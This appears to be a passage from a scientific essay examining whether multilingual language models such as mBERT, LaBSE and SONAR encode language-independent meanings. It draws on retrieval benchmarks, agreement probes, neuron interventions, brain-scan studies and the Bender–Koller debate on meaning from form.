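The available evidence for mBERT is discouraging. Its cosine similarities barely correlate with human similarity ratings for Arabic-English pairs or with translation quality. Nobody seems to have run the lawyer-and-author test on it across languages, but English BERT fails that test on English sentences.

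### What LaBSE and SONAR learn from translations

LaBSE, a Google encoder from 2020 that covers 109 languages, starts from a pretrained multilingual model and then, unlike mBERT, learns from translated pairs. In outline, it minimises

$$-\log \frac{e^{\cos(x,y)-m}}{e^{\cos(x,y)-m}+\sum_{n} e^{\cos(x,y_n)}}$$

where $y$ is the translation of $x$, the $y_n$ are other sentences in the target language, and $m$ is a margin by which the true translation has to win. This prevents the collapse to a single vector. But if the other sentences are on different topics, LaBSE can satisfy the objective without paying much attention to details.

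Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023), in *SONAR*, took a different route. Their encoder averages its token vectors into one sentence vector, and a decoder has to write the translation from that vector alone. Both parts started from an existing translation model. SONAR covers 200 languages, and the experiments behind it are unusually informative because Duquenne and colleagues trained several versions with different objectives:

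- Translation: write the sentence in another language.
- Reconstruction: write the same sentence again.
- Repair: write the original sentence from a corrupted copy.
- Closeness: reduce the squared distance between a sentence's vector and its translation's.

They tested each version by searching for translations, first among ordinary sentences, then with altered copies of the correct English sentence added. The alterations changed a name, a number or a causal relation, so this second search resembles the test with $t'$. The table gives averages over 200 languages. BLEU is scored out of 100 here, and lower is better in the last two columns.

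| Training objectives | Reconstruction, BLEU | Translation into English, BLEU | Search errors, % | Errors with altered sentences, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 28.6 | 33.2 | 1.3 | 19.6 |
| Translation and reconstruction | 94.6 | 17.6 | 15.9 | 65.7 |
| Translation and repair | 41.6 | 31.6 | 2.6 | 26.2 |
| Translation and closeness | 27.2 | 31.7 | 1.3 | 14.3 |
| SONAR: translation, closeness and a little repair | 32.4 | 32.9 | 1.4 | 15.2 |

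Adding reconstruction produced nearly perfect copies but ruined the shared space. To copy a sentence, the decoder needs information about its language and which of several synonyms it used, and these details mostly hinder translation. The second version also trained for half as many steps as the first, but it had converged quickly, so the shorter training is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

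If a program like vec2text can recover a sentence exactly, including its punctuation, from another encoder's vector, then that vector contains the thought, in the sense that anyone who has the sentence can work out what it means. It may still be a poor thought vector, because it holds so much other information that two sentences expressing the same thought have vectors that are far apart.

SONAR is a compromise, with the repair objective given only a hundredth of the weight of the translation objective. Its reconstruction of one news sentence about diabetes research changed "cautioned" to "warned" and "early days" to "early stages", but kept the speaker's name, university and province. Training the decoder further, with the encoder frozen, raised the reconstruction score from 32.4 to 41.7, so the vectors held more of the wording than the first decoder recovered.

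Aligned vectors preserve relations less reliably than names. *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders*, a forum post, encoded a paragraph explaining that one can "embed in French and decode in English". In the output, SONAR vectors were "decoded into French and encoded into English", which reverses the two languages. This is a single example, and a whole paragraph is a harder test than a sentence, but a shared thought space should preserve such relations.

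On the 98 languages that both encoders cover, LaBSE picked the wrong sentence 1.5% of the time in the ordinary search and 15.4% of the time with the altered sentences. SONAR's error rates were 0.1% and 9.3%. Training on translations evidently produces a much better shared space than anyone has demonstrated in mBERT, though the two kinds of model were tested too differently to compare directly. But with the altered sentences included, SONAR still placed some other sentence, usually one with an altered detail, closer than the true translation for roughly one sentence in eleven.

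### Agreement puzzles in four languages

If languages shared a thought space, a program trained to detect grammar in French vectors should also detect it in Italian ones. Nastase, Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Exploring syntactic information in sentence embeddings through multilingual subject-verb agreement* (2024), using parallel sentences in English, French, Italian and Romanian. They compressed each [CLS] vector with the kind of small network that Nastase and Merlo later used on English phrase patterns. The network had to pick, from eight sentences, the one that shared the input's pattern, so guessing would score about 0.125.

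| Trained on | Tested on English | French | Italian | Romanian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.975 | 0.160 | 0.141 | 0.144 |
| French | 0.207 | 0.978 | 0.206 | 0.150 |
| Italian | 0.179 | 0.372 | 0.982 | 0.161 |
| Romanian | 0.164 | 0.197 | 0.192 | 0.673 |
| All four | 0.780 | 0.865 | 0.811 | 0.432 |

Each network worked well in the language it was trained on and hardly at all in the others. The one partial exception was the network trained on Italian and tested on French, two languages that mark number in similar ways, largely through articles. A network trained on all four languages at once scored lower than those trained on each alone, and its compressed vectors clustered by language even when the patterns were the same.

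A second experiment put the sentences in puzzles. Merlo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe these in *Blackbird Language Matrices* as linguistic versions of Raven's matrices, the intelligence test in which people complete a series of shapes. Seven sentences follow a rule, beginning with "The computer with the program is broken" and "The computers with the program are broken", and the solver chooses the eighth. Some wrong answers break the sequence and others break agreement, for example by matching the verb to the nearest noun instead of the subject. To solve the puzzle, a system must track number and phrase structure across the sentences. In the version with the least varied vocabulary, scores within a language ranged from 0.73 to 0.95. The best score across languages was 0.47, again from Italian to French.

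Nastase and colleagues conclude that multilingual pretrained models don't share syntactic structure even between closely related languages. Their experiments can't support that, because the encoder they report using, google/electra-base-discriminator, isn't multilingual. Google's model card, on Hugging Face's *ELECTRA* page, lists the language as English, and the documentation for Keras' *ElectraBackbone model* gives the training text as English Wikipedia and a collection of books. There is little reason to expect an English encoder to represent French and Italian grammar in a common form.

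The French network scored 0.978 on vectors from an encoder trained on almost no French. That encoder can't have learned French grammar, so the network must have relied on visible markers such as "le" and "les", as Nastase and colleagues suspected. A high score within one language is therefore poor evidence of abstract grammar. Running the same four datasets through mBERT would be easy and would answer the study's original question.

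### Does mBERT use the same neurons for different languages?

There is some evidence that mBERT encodes grammar similarly across languages. According to *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024), Chi, Hewitt and Manning trained a probe on mBERT's token vectors in 2020 and found a syntactic subspace in which different languages overlap. Mueller, Xia and Linzen intervened on mBERT's neurons to test whether it relies on shared structure when it predicts words (*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, 2022).

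They gave mBERT sentences such as "The doctor near the cars [blank] it" and measured how strongly it preferred the wrong verb form:

$$y = \frac{p(\text{observe})}{p(\text{observes})}$$

Then they changed one neuron's activation to the value it would have had if the sentence had begun "The doctors", left everything else unchanged, and measured $y$ again. The neuron's effect is the relative change in $y$. For instance, if $y$ rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the effect is 1.5, and the neuron helps carry the subject's number to the verb.

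For each sentence structure tested in English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish, Mueller and colleagues took the 30 of mBERT's 9,984 neurons with the largest effects on agreement. Within English, different structures shared many of these neurons with each other but at most a negligible number with tests of common word pairs or plausible descriptions. That suggests mBERT has something like a general mechanism for English agreement. Between English and French, however, the overlap was mostly no greater than chance, and other language pairs looked similar. The effects did appear in similar layers in all five languages.

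XGLM, a multilingual model that predicts text from left to right, had significant overlap between languages in its agreement neurons, although most of them were specific to one language.

To reach the largest combined effect on simple agreement, Mueller and colleagues had to change 8.7% of mBERT's neurons in English (hundreds) and 29.8% in French (thousands). Two languages could share many of these neurons even if their top 30 differ. The top-30 comparison is therefore evidence against a small set of agreement neurons common to all languages, but it doesn't rule out a shared mechanism spread across many more neurons.

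mBERT's behaviour points the same way as the neurons. *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models* (2020) reports that it chose verb forms well in English, with mixed success in French and German, and poorly in Hebrew and Russian. If mBERT had one agreement mechanism for all its languages, the English skill should have carried over better than that. All of this concerns token vectors, not sentence embeddings.

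### One story in 58 languages and three groups of brains

Some evidence for a shared space comes from neuroscience. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, used brain scans of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in their native English, Chinese or French. They matched about 1,650 sentences across the three versions and computed mean-pooled vectors for each sentence, including the preceding part of the story in the input.

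In mBERT, the vectors for matching sentences became more similar up to layer 8, which was also the best layer for retrieving translations, and less similar after that. Zada and colleagues then had the story translated from English into 55 more languages and mapped all 58 by the similarity of their middle-layer vectors. The languages grouped by family, with separate clusters for Germanic, Romance, Balto-Slavic and Indo-Iranian. Languages also grouped by family in Libovický and colleagues' comparison.

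They take the map as a sign that mBERT learns relationships between languages within one space. The map is also evidence against a pure thought space, because the vectors separate the 58 texts by language even though they all tell the same story.

For the brain comparison, the researchers fitted a linear model that used the sentence vectors to predict activity at each point in a listener's brain. They trained it on eight parts of the story and tested it on the ninth. A model fitted to an English speaker also predicted French and Chinese speakers' brain activity at the matching sentences, in much the same regions and only slightly less accurately.

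This headline result came from three separate BERT models, each trained on one language, rather than from mBERT. When the English model predicted French speakers' brain responses, it used only English vectors and an English speaker's scans. The result shows that people's brains respond similarly to the same story in different languages, and that English BERT vectors track part of that response. It doesn't show that one language's vectors can replace another's.

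Zada and colleagues tested this directly in a further experiment. They fitted the model with mBERT's vectors for the listener's own language, then replaced them with its vectors for each of the other 57 languages. For English listeners, predictions were more accurate with languages whose mBERT vectors were more similar to those for English, with a correlation of 0.869. The corresponding correlation for French listeners was 0.786, but for Chinese listeners the choice of language made little difference.

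Vectors from one language can therefore partly replace those from another, which is real evidence of sharing. The high correlations add less than they seem to. If $W$ is the fitted linear model, $e$ an English vector and $g$ its German counterpart, then

$$Wg = We + W(g-e)$$

so when $g$ is close to $e$, the two predictions will be close too. Most of that pattern would follow from mBERT's geometry whatever the brain was doing.

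Correlation with brain activity can't show which property of the vectors predicts the signal. A linear model with hundreds of weights can use anything in the vectors that varies with the signal, including the topic of a scene or how predictable its words are. Scans also average over seconds of listening, so they are poorly suited to distinguishing who saved whom. *The Little Prince* is one children's book, in professional translations meant to preserve its meaning, so it probably makes languages look more alike than everyday speech would.

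### Disabling the shared part

Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, tried to go beyond correlation by damaging models and checking how the predictions changed. They used the same recordings and six language models from the LLaMA2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, all far larger than mBERT and different in design.

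They trained each model further on English, Chinese and French, then estimated each parameter's importance by multiplying its value by its gradient, which measures how much the training error changes when the parameter changes. Some parameters were important in all three languages, and others mainly in one. Setting the top 1% of the shared parameters to zero reduced the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity by 60% on average. Disabling parameters specific to one language reduced it less overall, and mostly for native speakers of that language. Disabling the English or French parameters also worsened predictions for speakers of the other of those two languages more than for Chinese speakers.

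So the models do rely on parameters that matter in several languages. The 60% figure is harder to interpret because the damage wrecked the models. For one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers report perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. It rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, while guessing at random from the model's vocabulary would give about 150,000. A model in that state has lost far more than a store of shared concepts, so almost any prediction made from its vectors would be less accurate.

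Cui and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They compared the damage with that from removing random parameters, and the losses were concentrated in brain regions known to process language. Both points make a completely general breakdown a less likely explanation. They suggest that better controls would remove different numbers of parameters and compare lesions that harm the model's language ability equally.

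The same experiment shows that vectors from different languages can move closer together because they have lost structure. In the intact Qwen model, final-layer vectors formed distinct clusters for the three languages. Removing the shared parameters made the clusters partly merge, and probes for sentence length and syntax did worse in every language.

### Shared concepts in later language models

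Studies of later models support the idea of shared concepts more strongly than any study of BERT does, though they mostly examine a single token's vector during text generation. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) asked LLaMA2 and BLOOM factual questions in up to 12 languages, such as "What is the capital of Canada?", and compared the vectors at the last token of the question. The cosine similarity between the English vectors and those for other languages peaked at around 0.8 in the middle layers.

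Every prompt ended with the same phrase, so high similarity alone would mean little. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared questions with different content. In LLaMA2, the similarity between a question about Canada's capital in one language and a question about Spain's official language in another began to drop at about layer 9. For questions about the capitals of Canada and Spain, it began to drop at about layer 12. For the same question in two languages, it stayed high until layer 28. A claim about thought vectors needs this kind of control, which LLaMA2 passes for simple facts.

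The shared space isn't neutral between languages, however. When Wang and colleagues converted LLaMA2's middle-layer vectors into words, most of the words were English, even for Chinese questions. BLOOM's words were from a more even mix of languages. A correct answer in the middle layers also doesn't guarantee a correct output. When asked in Chinese for Canada's capital, LLaMA2 had "Ottawa" in its middle layers but answered "Toronto".

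Grammar can be shared too. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* found one dimension that represents whether the subject is singular or plural in both English and Spanish. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, studied verb endings in 29 languages by copying the output of one attention head at a time from a prompt with one subject into a prompt with another. Languages whose verbs change with the subject tended to depend on the same heads. English resembled them most in the third person singular, where its verbs change. Sharing was much weaker with languages that lack such endings. The prompts explicitly asked for a conjugation, so the result may not carry over to ordinary sentences.

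Vectors for different languages can also stay separate. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) had Qwen3-8B reason about the same English questions in 15 languages. The vectors for each language occupied a separate region at every layer they show, including the middle ones.

That needn't contradict Wang and colleagues. Xu and Zhang averaged the vectors over all the reasoning and all the questions, which removes most of the content and leaves whatever is constant about each language. If a vector is roughly a shared concept plus a shift for the language, as in mBERT, averaging this way will isolate the shift, while the shared concept will show up when individual questions are compared. The shift may still affect the model's answers. When the model reasoned in a language other than English and then answered in English, an average of 36.0%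 of its answers were distinct from one another, compared with 28.6% when it reasoned in English. Other languages may lead the model to different ideas, or it may simply be less predictable in languages it was trained on less.

### Can text alone supply the thoughts?

Suppose an encoder passed every one of these tests. Some researchers would still deny that its vectors represent thoughts. Bender and Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on linguistic form has no way to learn meaning. They treat meaning as a relation

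$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

between expressions $E$ and communicative intents $I$, the things that speakers use those expressions to convey. Intents are usually about something outside language. BERT's training text contains only $E$, and on their view no quantity of it will supply the other half of the relation.

Their best-known illustration is an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded English speakers. It learns the statistics of their messages well enough to cut the cable and impersonate one of them. It handles small talk smoothly, but then a bear attacks the other islander, who describes the sticks to hand and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has no useful advice because it has never connected the words "stick" or "bear" with anything in the world.

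Bender and Koller also considered systems that were beginning to learn translation from separate collections of text in each language. If these became as good as systems trained on translated pairs, they would conclude that accurate translation does not require understanding, rather than that their argument had been refuted. Anyone who accepts this reasoning won't take aligned vectors as evidence of understanding, however good the alignment.

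Piantadosi and Hill replied in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that reference is only one part of meaning and isn't always necessary. People use words like "justice" without any object to point to, and can discuss animals they have never seen. On their account, a concept gets its meaning largely from its relations to other concepts. Knowing what "debt" means is mostly knowing how debts relate to lending, promises and repayment. A model could learn such relations from text. They argue that researchers can't determine whether it has done so by pointing to its training data, and have to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

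Zada and colleagues' comparison of their three single-language BERTs bears on this part of the dispute, because the models had no training text in common that could have made their vectors similar. The researchers learned a rotation from half the sentences and tested it on the other half, where the correlation peaked at 0.154 above the level for untrained models. So text in different languages does lead to somewhat similar relations between sentences. The figure is low, perhaps partly because 825 sentences are few for learning a rotation in 768 dimensions.

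The standard that a sentence's meaning is its place among other sentences can also count against BERT. The thought that the lawyer saved the author plays a very different role from the thought that the author saved the lawyer. If the distances between vectors put a sentence closer to its reversal than to its paraphrase, the vectors misplace the sentence by this standard, even if a better method of reading them could recover who saved whom.

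Comparing vectors cannot test reference, even if the encoder was trained on translations. A translated pair records a human judgement that two sentences mean the same, which is more than plain text provides, but it connects neither sentence to anything outside language. An encoder could learn that most people write with the right hand and that the heart is slightly to the left, and could use such facts to match "left" with German "links". Someone would still have to show it which side is which. Bender and Koller would say that the encoder never learned what "left" means, while Piantadosi and Hill would say that it had learned a good part of it.
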